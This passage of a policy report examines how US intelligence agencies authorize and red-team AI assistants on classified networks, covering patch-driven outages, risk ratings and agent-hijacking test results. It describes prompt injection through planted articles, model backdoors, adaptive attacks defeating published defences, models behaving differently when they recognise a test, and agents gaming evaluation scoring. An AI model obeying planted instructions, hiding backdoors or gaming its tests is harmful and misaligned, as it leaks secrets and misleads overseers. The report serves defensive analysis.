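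The outage came within days of failures at Microsoft, in banking and in air traffic systems, so many people suspected an attack. Clayton ruled out a cyberattack or a coordinated effort by a foreign state, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the failures "completely unrelated", according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). Clayton and other officials told Congress that they had seen no sign of adversaries exploiting the time that patching required. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer thought the timing was too coincidental and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation.

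AI's role in the outage is much less certain than that of patching. Starks's *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) reports different claims from different people.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Patching of PHP caused the NSA outage | Clayton, with support from unnamed sources |
| AI is finding flaws faster, which puts pressure on agencies to patch | Clayton and Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee |
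| The rush to patch AI-found flaws probably contributed to the recent outages in general | Warner, and unnamed officials and company representatives who briefed Congress |
| AI found the PHP flaws | Unconfirmed: Matishak reported on November 18 that it was still unknown |

The outage therefore shows that patching can damage a classified network, but it is unclear whether AI led to the damage. People may have found the PHP flaws without AI, and the NSA would have faced the same problem either way. AI would still make such problems more common by increasing the number of urgent patches.

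### What separation protects

Isolating a network like NSANet keeps outsiders from connecting to it and also makes AI harder to use against it. The simulated network in the UK test had no internet access, but the testers gave the model a way to act on it. A foreign service attacking an isolated network would have to provide that access itself or rely on software prepared in advance.

But isolated networks run much of the same software as other networks. The NSA had to patch PHP on a classified network, even though the language is best known for running public websites. An insider could still exploit an unpatched flaw there, as could malicious code that arrives in an update or on a portable drive. In 2008, malicious code from a flash drive spread through the US military's classified systems, as Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn disclosed two years later.

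Isolated networks can also be slower to update. An organization with connected computers can download and install a patch the same day, but staff on a classified network have to download it elsewhere, check it, move it through a guard and often test it with old or specially written programs. The four weeks between the PHP patch and the NSA outage fit this pattern but don't prove it, because the agency may have patched its most exposed systems much earlier. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. An attacker who gets into an isolated network may then find that the easiest systems to take over are old ones the agency hasn't updated because nobody outside could reach them.

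An agency can weaken this protection by putting a capable AI agent on a classified network, because the agent would already have the connection that a foreign service would struggle to set up. An adversary who hijacked the agent with a planted document could use its hacking skills, which is another reason to limit the agent's tools and permissions.

Keeping classified networks separate does not protect the unclassified systems that agencies use for recruitment, contracts and open-source research. An intruder who breaks into these systems can learn who works for an agency and what the agency is interested in, even if they find no secret documents.

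### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker knows at once whether an exploit has worked, and automated tools do well when success is that clear, but a defender may never know whether a change prevented an attack. An attacker whose exploit fails can also try again, while a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down. The NSA outage two months later fits his argument well.

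The opposing argument is that defenders can get the strongest models first. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer restrictions on security work, but only to approved users. It was also reporting the two zero-days from its internal test to the software's maintainers so that they could fix them before anyone else found them. Horne warned about attacks but also said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

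Chismon's argument is much weaker for finding flaws than for installing fixes, because a defender who tests software on a separate copy gets the same clear signal as an attacker without risking a live system. Early access therefore helps most if discovering a flaw leads quickly to a patch that organizations install. The head start may be short if DeepSeek's lag of about eight months in general ability also holds for hacking. Once a patch is public, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong with the older version.

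Software makers with early access may therefore gain more than attackers, while organizations that patch slowly become more vulnerable. Intelligence agencies could be in both groups. The NSA has expert staff and a good chance of early access, but it also has isolated networks that are hard to update. An agency that finds a flaw may also want to keep it secret for its own spying, and the government has a separate process for reviewing that choice.

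Faster and safer patching would probably protect an agency's own networks more than a better model for finding flaws, since the agency already has more flaws to fix than it can easily handle. It could test each patch on a copy of the network, install it on a few machines before the rest, and keep a way to undo it. AI could help with the testing. The NCSC is working on a more ambitious system, Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across British government networks. Chismon acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to make such automatic fixes safe enough, and advised organizations to begin with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarize threat reports for human analysts.

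## How does an agency decide that an AI system may run on a classified network?

Before a system runs on a classified network, a senior official must accept its risks in writing. This decision, called an authorization to operate, ends a process that the government designed for ordinary software. The process handles unsafe files and excessive access fairly well, but it is weaker for AI because a model's behaviour can change after the official signs and nobody can yet measure some of the risks.

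### The steps and the rules behind them

An agency follows the seven steps of a NIST framework, SP 800-37. *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), or CNSSI 1253, contains most of the rules for the early steps. It was issued by the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security rules for those systems across the government. The protections, called controls, come from SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue that groups them into 20 families, such as access control and supply chain risk.

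ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, or Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503, sets the rules on who decides. The current version dates from October 25, 2024, and replaced one from 2015.

| Step | Main documents | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | SP 800-37 | The agency and the system's owner |
| Categorize | CNSSI 1253 | Owners of the information rate it, and the authorizing official approves |
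| Select controls | CNSSI 1253, SP 800-53 | The system's owner chooses, and the authorizing official approves |
| Implement controls | SP 800-53 | The system's owner |
| Assess | ICD 503 | A separate security assessor |
| Authorize | ICD 503 | The authorizing official |
| Monitor | ICD 503 | The agency |

President Trump changed the legal basis of these rules in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) revoked the 1990 directive that gave CNSS the authority to issue CNSSI 1253, re-established the committee, and made NIST's standards the minimum for national security systems unless the committee decides otherwise. It gave the committee 90 days to review all its existing rules and another 90, until about December 9, 2026, to withdraw or revise those that needed it. The 2022 version of CNSSI 1253 probably still applies, because an order to review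 the existing rules implies that they stay in force in the meantime.

### Rating the harm and choosing controls

An agency categorizes a system by rating how much harm would follow if the system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. A low rating means limited harm, moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm. For most federal systems, the highest of the three ratings determines the controls for the whole system. For national security systems, agencies keep the ratings separate, so a system can be rated high for confidentiality and low for availability, and its owner doesn't have to pay for backup equipment the system doesn't need.

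The agency uses the three ratings to select a standard set of controls. CNSS designed these sets assuming that insider threats exist and that foreign hackers may already be inside the system. The sets don't fully cover classified information or connections between networks at different levels, so the agency adds overlays, which are ready-made adjustments for particular situations. It can then remove a control if the system doesn't face the risk it addresses, but not because the control is too expensive. The agency records any control it needs but can't provide in the system's security plan and on a list of weaknesses to fix.

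### Who signs

The head of each agency appoints an authorizing official, who must be a government employee and is normally the chief information officer. That official appoints an assessor, who checks whether the controls work but may not make the final decision. The official then authorizes the system, authorizes it with conditions, or refuses, and must give reasons for the decision.

ODNI tells officials to accept only the minimum risk that the mission requires. They can delegate some decisions, but not a decision about a system whose breach could cause severe or catastrophic harm. The agency's head remains responsible no matter who approves the system. Other agencies also have a stake in the decision, because a risk that one agency accepts can spread through their interconnected systems.

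### What the rules add for AI

In January 2025, ODNI issued a separate directive, ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence*. It requires each agency to have a chief AI officer, whom officials consult during authorization when necessary. Agencies must record their models in a shared registry, track where each one came from and keep testing them for unexpected changes in performance. ODNI also called for minimum standards for documenting training data.

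The chief AI officer has to judge whether a model could reasonably reveal or recreate classified data it has handled. If it could, its answers carry the highest classification and strictest handling markings of all that data, unless established guidance supports different ones. An agency that fine-tuned an assistant on top secret reports might therefore have to mark the assistant's summary of a newspaper article top secret. This rule guards against the leaks researchers have demonstrated, but it could make the assistant's answers hard to share.

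It is unclear how much of ICD 505 still applies. ODNI based the directive's risk rules on NSM-25, a Biden administration memorandum. Trump revoked that memorandum and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026. The White House's replacement, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days and a strategy with baseline AI security practices within 120 days. Both deadlines had passed by early October. Outsiders may not know whether officials met them, because some of the results could be classified.

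### Lists of attacks

An assessor needs to know which attacks to look for. DoD (2025), the Defense Department's guide to authorizing AI systems, relies heavily on ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI that the research nonprofit MITRE maintains. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's purpose, such as gaining access or stealing data. The guide matches threats at each stage of an AI system's life with controls from CNSSI 1253, so a team worried about data poisoning can start from a list of suggested protections. The guide is advisory, and systems that handle the most sensitive intelligence must also follow the intelligence community's own policies.

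A second list, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), gives attacks standard names and sorts them by features such as the attacker's goals and knowledge. The current edition became final on March 24, 2025, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025). ATLAS is probably more useful for tracing how an attack would unfold, and the NIST list for checking that the team hasn't missed a whole category of attack.

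NIST is also writing overlays for AI, so that each agency would not have to work out for itself how hundreds of general controls apply to a model. The project covers five uses: assistants based on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST (2026), an outline from January, covers only predictive AI, with machinery maintenance and the screening of job applicants as examples. It extends familiar controls to models. For example, the rule that users should have only the access they need would also apply to models and the software that feeds them data.

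The work is behind schedule. NIST had planned to publish full drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. On October 20 it replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" on the project's page, but NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) still listed only a concept paper and the January outline. The volume on agents is planned last, so an agency assessing the analyst's assistant has no finished overlay to use. The outline is also based on moderate ratings, which would be too low for most classified systems.

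FDD argues that existing frameworks don't fully cover agents, because an attacker who misleads an agent can make it act on the government's behalf. This is partly right, because NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, has no simple control that stops a model from following a stranger's instructions. But its controls can limit what an agent has access to, much as they do for a human user. NIST seems to recognize that there may be gaps, since it asked reviewers whether AI requires controls that the catalogue lacks.

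### The NSA's advice on deployment

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) was the first publication of the NSA's AI Security Center. The NSA wrote it with US and allied partners for organizations that run AI built by others, including owners of national security systems. Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* summarizes its recommendations. Under the guidance, an agency should require the developer to provide a threat model, an account of how someone might attack the system, and should examine the list of training data sources if there is one. It should also log the system's inputs, outputs and errors, have outside experts try to break in before deployment, and repeat the full evaluation whenever it changes to a new version of the model.

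The NSA does not appear to have replaced this 2024 guidance, though it has since published more specific advice on data, supply chains and agents. The NSA says it joined other agencies in October 2026 in issuing guidance on preparing for and managing incidents during AI training and evaluation. The 2024 advice that matters most for authorization is to repeat the evaluation for each new version, because a small improvement in a model's general ability can come with a new weakness.

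### A worked example: the analyst's assistant

The shipyard assistant shows how these steps fit together. The ratings below are illustrative. A real agency would base its ratings on classified information about its network and adversaries.

The agency first rates the information that the assistant handles, then takes the highest rating in each column.

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
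|---|---|---|---|
| Classified reports | High | High | Moderate |
| Articles copied from the internet | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Analysts' questions and the assistant's answers | High | High | Moderate |
| **Whole system** | **High** | **High** | **Moderate** |

The questions rate high for confidentiality because they show what the agency wants to know. The answers rate high for integrity because a false one could mislead a commander. Availability rates moderate because analysts could search the reports themselves if the assistant failed. Because two of the ratings are high, the authorizing official can't delegate the decision.

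The team then traces the data and looks for threats wherever it crosses a boundary. NIST's general guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, has a table for combining likelihood and impact. On a three-level scale, the overall risk is high only if both ratings are high, and low whenever the likelihood is low.

| Where data crosses a boundary | Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
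| Public website to classified network | The model file contains malicious code | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Public website to classified network | The weights contain a backdoor | Low | High | Low |
| Internet to open-source collection | An article contains false claims or hidden instructions | High | High | High |
| Stored reports to model | An analyst receives material from a compartment they can't access | Moderate | High | Moderate |
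| Model to message tool | A hijacked assistant sends secrets to an uncleared colleague | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Server to portable drive | An insider copies the weights | Low | High | Low |

A planted article is the most likely threat because anyone can publish one. Malicious code and misdirected messages have only a moderate impact because the network's isolation makes it hard to get secrets out of the agency.

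Next, the team chooses controls. The codes in the table refer to entries in SP 800-53.

| Threat | Main controls | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | A format that holds only weights; checks on the file and its publisher (SI-7, SR-11) | Low |
| Backdoor | Records of the model's origin (SR-4); few tools and permissions (AC-6) | Low, but very uncertain |
| Planted article | A separate model, without secrets or tools, reads public articles and fills in a form that ordinary software checks (SI-10); answers link to their sources | Moderate |
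| Closed compartment | The search program checks the user's clearance before it retrieves anything (AC-3) | Low |
| Hijacked messages | No message tool in the first version (AC-6) | None until the agency adds the tool |
| Stolen weights | Encryption and limits on outgoing data (SC-28, SC-7) | Low |

The main remaining risk is that a false article will distort an answer, because the model that reads public articles can still copy a false claim into the form.

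In this case the official might authorize the assistant with conditions. The approval would cover one version of the model, with the message tool switched off. Analysts would have to check the sources for any claim they put in a report, and the agency would have to test the system again before changing the model, its standing instructions or its tools. The official, probably the agency's chief information officer, would sign and accept the remaining risk, which is moderate. If that risk were high, the official would also have to notify the chief information officer for the intelligence community.

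The backdoor's rating is the least reliable part of the assessment. Nobody knows how many models have backdoors, so "low" is a guess. If the team had guessed "moderate", the overall risk would also have been moderate. An official should ask which ratings come from evidence and which come from judgment. Attack tests can provide evidence about some of the other threats, for example by measuring how often planted instructions work.

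### Approvals that go out of date

An authorization normally describes a system as it was when the assessor examined it. An AI assistant may change much more often than it is examined. The developer may release a new version of the model, an engineer may rewrite the assistant's instructions, or the agency may add thousands of articles to the collection. If the agency makes one significant change a week, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious weakness, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will do so within a year.

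Freezing the model doesn't solve this problem, because the analyst's assistant could run on the same weights for years and still change its answer after someone adds an article. ISOO (2026), a notice from the office that oversees the government's classification rules, calls an AI system "closed" if its behaviour stays the same unless someone deliberately modifies it, and includes models that receive no updates. The assistant fits better in the notice's mixed category, which covers systems that take in outside information but don't pass on what users tell them.

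CNSS warns that an agency cannot choose a system's controls once for the system's whole life. DoD recommends reviewing an AI system's ratings at least every time the department reauthorizes it. But agencies have traditionally reauthorized systems about every three years, which is far too long between reviews for a model that may have several new versions in one year.

A company that hosts the model could change it without the agency's involvement. NSPM-11 tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency could use this rule to require a new test before each update. But if an update fixes a security flaw, attackers could exploit the flaw while the agency tests the update.

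### Continuous authorization

With continuous authorization, an agency checks a system's security all the time instead of waiting for its approval to expire. The Defense Department has allowed this since 2022 for programs that monitor their controls continuously, can respond to an attack as it happens and use an approved process for developing software. In September 2025 the department announced a broader change, replacing its risk management process with one that relies more on automation and continuous monitoring and less on periodic paperwork.

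The authorizing official could set limits in advance on how often the analyst's assistant may follow instructions planted in its documents and how far its accuracy may fall. Every night, a program might ask the assistant a fixed set of questions, including some with planted articles among the documents. If the assistant exceeded either limit, the agency would return to the previous version until someone found the cause. Small changes could go ahead if the assistant passed, but a new tool would still require the official's approval.

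Continuous authorization is the best answer to outdated approvals, but it works only for failures that the tests can detect, which probably excludes most backdoors. Developers might also adjust the assistant until it passed the nightly questions without making it safer against new attacks, so the agency would have to keep changing the questions. Continuous authorization also takes staff time, because someone has to investigate the failures.

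### Slow approvals and unapproved tools

The opposite complaint is that authorization takes too long. *Outpaced*, an August 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes authorization as still a major barrier to getting secure systems to the military quickly, despite decades of attempts at reform.

Delaying approval can also create security risks. An analyst who can't get an assistant on the classified network might type a carefully worded question into a public chatbot. ISOO prohibits staff from entering classified information into any AI system that is connected to the internet or to systems not accredited for such information. But a question can reveal an agency's interest in a particular shipyard even if it contains no classified text. ISOO acknowledges that agencies often adopt AI faster than officials can write rules for it. No public data show how often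 intelligence staff use unapproved tools, so this argument for faster approval is plausible but hard to weigh.

### Reusing another agency's approval

ODNI requires intelligence agencies, as far as practical, to accept each other's security assessments without repeating the tests, unless the accepting agency's authorizing official considers more testing necessary. Agencies must also accept the approvals that Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give their own systems to handle US intelligence, if the classification levels are equivalent.

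Reuse works well for checks on the model file, because one agency can confirm who published the file, scan it for malicious code and record the result for the others. But ODNI advises agencies to test any differences in how they set up a system, and with AI those differences account for much of the risk. In the worked example, only the malicious code and the backdoor come with the model. The other threats depend on the agency's own documents, permissions, tools and servers. Reuse can also spread a mistake, because a backdoor that the first agency misses may reach every agency that relies on its assessment.

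### The push for speed

NSPM-11 has increased the pressure on authorizing officials. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff without delay. It also gives agencies 120 days to update their purchasing rules so they can quickly bring in models from several companies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

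The memorandum still leaves authorization in place. It calls for rigorous security testing, and NSPM-12, which Trump signed a week later, makes agency heads accountable for defending their systems. The greater danger may be in how officials use their discretion. They now have to justify refusing or delaying a popular model to superiors who are under presidential orders to move faster, but if they approve one too early, they may never learn that an adversary took advantage.

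Approving a system with conditions, as in the worked example, can relieve some of this pressure. Staff would get a useful tool sooner, and the official could see how it performed before deciding whether to let it send messages.

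## What do red-team tests measure, and how far can their results be trusted?

A red team attacks a system with permission, to find its weaknesses before an adversary does. A successful attack shows that the system has a weakness, but if every attack fails, the system may be secure or the team may have tried the wrong attacks. In an evaluation published in January 2025, US government testers raised the attack success rate against one AI agent from 11 to 81 percent by writing new attacks, with no change to the agent. An official who reads a low success rate therefore needs to know who attacked the system and how hard they tried.

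### How a red team works

Suppose an agency has a red team attack the shipyard assistant before the authorizing official approves it. The team first sets a goal that anyone could check afterwards, such as making the assistant leave a new submarine out of its summary.

The team then decides how much access its imaginary adversary has. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. At the highest, the attacker has the weights and can watch the model's internal calculations. At the next, the attacker sees the probability that the model gives each possible token, and at the lowest, only the text the model writes. If the agency started from an open-weight model, its red team should have the original weights, because an adversary would have them too.

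People build attacks by trial and error, planting a passage, reading the assistant's answer and rewording the passage. A program can repeat the same process, proposing many attacks, scoring the model's responses and revising the most promising attacks. Calculating an attack from the model's weights works very well on image models, but Nasr and colleagues found it still unreliable on language models, where skilled people often do better than programs. One method that uses the weights makes 256,000 queries to tune a string of only 20 tokens.

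The team has to run each attack several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same text. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from Gray Swan's hijacking competition, many failed against the same model on which they had worked before.

The scoring rules also affect the result. The competition usually counted an attack as successful only if the model also hid it from the user, as judged by a second language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but the published success rate for attacks on it is 8.5 percent because the model hid the attack in only about half of those cases. An agency worried about leaks would care more about the 16 percent, since the information has leaked whether or not the user notices.

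### Testing the model and testing the system

Many published figures describe how a model behaves when testers have already put a planted passage in front of it. In the shipyard assistant, the search program has to retrieve the passage first, and the software around the model may block what the model tries to do:

P(leak) = P(passage retrieved) × P(model obeys, if retrieved) × P(message goes out, if model obeys)

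If the search program retrieves the passage half the time, the model follows its instructions in 2 percent of those cases, and the message tool blocks nine out of ten improper messages, the chance of a leak is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. A test of the model alone measures only how often it follows the instructions, which here is 2 percent.

A whole system can also be weaker than its model. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft Copilot, secrets leaked because a link filter missed an unusual way of writing a web address. A test of the model alone would not have found this flaw.

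In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Nathaniel Bastian (2025) identifies eight places where an attacker could interfere with a military AI system. At three of them, the attacker acts on the model directly, by altering it, querying it to extract information, or showing it a trigger or a deceptive patch. The other five are the environment where the system collects training data, the sensors, the link from the sensors to storage, the database, and the feed into the running model. Bastian manages SABER, a DARPA program to build a red team for battlefield AI. He told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*).

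Commercial testing is moving in the same direction. *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the AI company Reflection, describes a three-week Gray Swan contest that offered large prizes for hijacking agents inside software that companies ship.

### The government's agent-hijacking tests

The January 2025 evaluation came from the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, the institute became CAISI that June, and it has since been renamed again, as shown in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that the testers attacked an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. They used AgentDojo, a public test kit from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. An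 attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instructions.

The strongest attack in the existing kit worked 11 percent of the time. The testers then worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to write new attacks using a random selection of the workspace tasks, and tested them on other workspace tasks. Keeping some tasks back shows whether an attack works on tasks it wasn't developed on, much as NIST kept models secret when it tested backdoor detectors. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the system.

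The testers also measured success rates separately for five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent, but the rate varied widely by task. The agent often ran a malicious program when told to, while the file theft, which would have done far more damage, succeeded much less often. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average chance of at least one success rose to 80 percent.

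Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, and newer models resist hijacking much better. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives more recent results from the Gray Swan contest, whose data CAISI helped analyse. The table shows the results for the most and least resistant models, counted in three ways.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
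|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which any attack succeeded | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Successes when researchers replayed 2,679 attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% | 45% |

Competitors succeeded at least once in a third of the scenarios, even though only 0.5 percent of attempts worked, so the success rate per attempt may not show how many scenarios are vulnerable.

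GLM-5.2's perfect score in CAISI's July 2026 tests needs similar care, because it covered only publicly known attacks.

### What zero successes can show

If an attack has a true success rate *p*, and the team makes *n* independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is:

P(no successes) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the true success rate of an attack were 1 percent, a red team making 300 attempts would see no successes with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A team that sees none can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true success rate is no more than about 1 percent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 attempts without a success.

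An adversary can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 percent, the chance is about 63 percent after 100 attempts.

| True success rate | Chance that 300 test attempts all fail | Chance an adversary succeeds within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
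| 1% | 5% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 1% | 10% |

In the third row, the red team would probably find nothing, but an adversary who planted 1,000 documents would probably succeed. Dziemian and colleagues make a similar point about scale, noting that an agent may process thousands of outside documents a day.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. In the January 2025 test, 25 tries raised the average success rate only to 80 percent, probably because some tasks were much harder to hijack than others, as with Claude Opus 4.6. The same problem can make a test look larger than it is. If the 300 failures came from 10 ideas that the team tried 30 times each, and each idea either always works or never does, then the team has tested only 10 ideas, and as many as 26 percent of similar ideas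 could still work.

More seriously, the figures apply only to the kinds of attack the team tried. Nobody can draw a random sample of the attacks a foreign intelligence service might invent, as a pollster can with voters. Repeating the old attacks a million times in January 2025 would have given a very precise estimate of their success rate, about 11 percent, but would not have revealed the attack that worked 81 percent of the time.

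The competition's results also depend on who took part. Dziemian and colleagues report that 4.82 percent of attempts against agents that use tools succeeded, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.68 to 4.96 percent. The interval is narrow because there were so many attempts, but a different group of competitors could have produced a rate well outside it, since a few skilled people contributed a disproportionate share of the successes. Successes against each model also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the competitors showed no sign of running out of working attacks, although they could reuse ones that had worked.

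### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the team tailored its attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90 percent for most of them.

One simple defence uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against these defences, but a program that adapted its attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. People in an online contest also found 265 working attacks against the markers and 178 against the repeated request.

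The team gave its attackers plenty of computing power because it wanted to know only whether anyone could beat a defence. An agency also needs to know how much time and resources that would take. A defence that takes a determined adversary a month to beat may still be useful, especially if the agency changes it before then.

Adapting is also harder when an attacker gets no feedback. Someone who plants an article for a classified assistant to read will not normally see its answer, so they can't tell which wording came closest to working. They would have to practise on another model. The competition suggests this could work well if the practice model is hard to attack. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time against each of the other models, while attacks developed on the weakest models rarely beat the strongest. An agency's red team could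 start with attacks that have beaten the most resistant public models.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Simulated companies have invented staff and unusually tidy files, and a suspicious instruction in an otherwise dull task may also be a clue. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, responded by calling for methods of dealing with this "evaluation awareness".

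Suppose, as an invented example, that a model recognizes 80 percent of test scenarios as tests. It obeys planted instructions 0.1 percent of the time in those scenarios and 2 percent of the time in situations it treats as real. The red team would measure a rate of about 0.5 percent (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2), while the rate in actual use would be 2 percent, about four times as high. The error could also go the other way, if a model obeys planted instructions more often in scenarios it identifies as tests. It is unclear how large either effect is in hijacking tests.

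More realistic tests should help. For example, the competition's organizers built their coding scenarios from records of real coding sessions. An agency could go further by hiding test articles among the documents its assistant handles every day, as long as analysts could identify and discard the affected answers. Even realistic tests would miss a backdoor if its trigger never appeared in them.

Models can also distort test results by cheating. CAISI searched the logs of its own agent evaluations and discovered that some agents had found the solutions or exploited the way the software awarded points. Such cheating would make an agent look more capable, not safer, but it shows why people should check samples of the logs behind an automatic score. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand for this reason.

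### What defence agencies have made public

The Pentagon has invited large groups of its own staff to look for problems in language models. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office paid people for their findings in a spring 2024 exercise, according to OrangeSlices' *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. In a later exercise, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts used fictional patients to test three models as medical advisers and as tools for summarizing patient notes. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

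Officials told DefenseScoop that the findings included demographic bias, but said little else about them and did not name the models (*Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare*, 2025). Without the number of attempts or the seriousness of each problem, the figure of 800 doesn't show how safe the models were. The participants were also imitating ordinary medical work, so the exercise was probably better at finding mistakes than at predicting what a hostile government could do.

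SABER, a 24-month program that DARPA launched in March 2025, is closer to a military red team. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most attacks on AI had taken place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's *SABER* describes the security risks of battlefield AI in operation as "largely unknown".

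The program has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In one, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the other, it tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The attackers can combine physical objects, hacking, electronic warfare and attacks on the AI itself, and the organizers vary how much they know about the target. Bastian gives this formula for the red team's effectiveness:

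*R* = 1 / (θ₁*P* + θ₂*T* + θ₃*C*)

For the ground vehicle, *P* is its speed under attack divided by its normal speed. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale, and the θ values are weights that add up to 1. If an attack cuts the vehicle's speed from 20 to 8 kilometres an hour, *P* is 0.4. If *T* is 0.5, *C* is 0.3 and the weights are equal, *R* is 2.5.

It makes sense to include time and cost, because a cheap attack is more dangerous than an expensive one that does the same damage. But the combined score can be misleading. If the team halved its preparation time and changed nothing else, *R* would rise by 26 percent, more than the 20 percent improvement SABER requires by the third experiment, even though the vehicle would be no slower. Bastian also calls 1/*R* a stand-in for the system's security risk. But under this formula, 1/*R* falls as attacks become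 cheaper or more damaging, so a lower number would mean a higher risk.

The NSA and US Cyber Command are among SABER's partners, but the program's results will be of little use for assessing AI assistants. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the program excludes language models and covers only smaller models that classify or detect things, so its findings may be more relevant to imagery analysis. No exercise results appear to be public. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract in May 2026, so the work may continue into 2028.

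### From open tests to classified systems

An open test may use the same model as a classified system, but the agency's version may have different training, documents, tools and safeguards. Developers often reduce or remove the safeguards on models they give to CAISI, according to NIST (2026). This helps evaluators find out what a model can do, but it doesn't show how often the finished product would fail.

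The government is trying to close this gap. The agreements with developers that NIST announced in May 2026 allow testing in classified environments. TRAINS, a task force on the national security risks of AI, includes experts from the NSA and the Defense Department, and by that month it had members from more than 10 agencies. The public can't tell how many classified tests have taken place or what the results were.

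Secrecy also makes thorough testing harder. Gray Swan's contest drew on hundreds of people with very different ideas, but only people with clearances can attack a classified system. DARPA requires participants in SABER's field exercises to have at least a Secret clearance, and said that on-site work would make it hard to use a crowd of testers in different places. The program also excludes techniques classified above Secret, which could include some of the best methods US agencies know. DARPA must approve any publication, so outside researchers may not be able to check the work.

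An agency could get around part of this problem by building an unclassified copy of its assistant that holds invented reports, and inviting the public to attack it. Cleared testers could then try the most successful attacks on the real system. The copy would have to hide which tools the agency uses and which subjects it studies, and each change made to hide them would make the copy less accurate.

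### Does red-teaming give false assurance?

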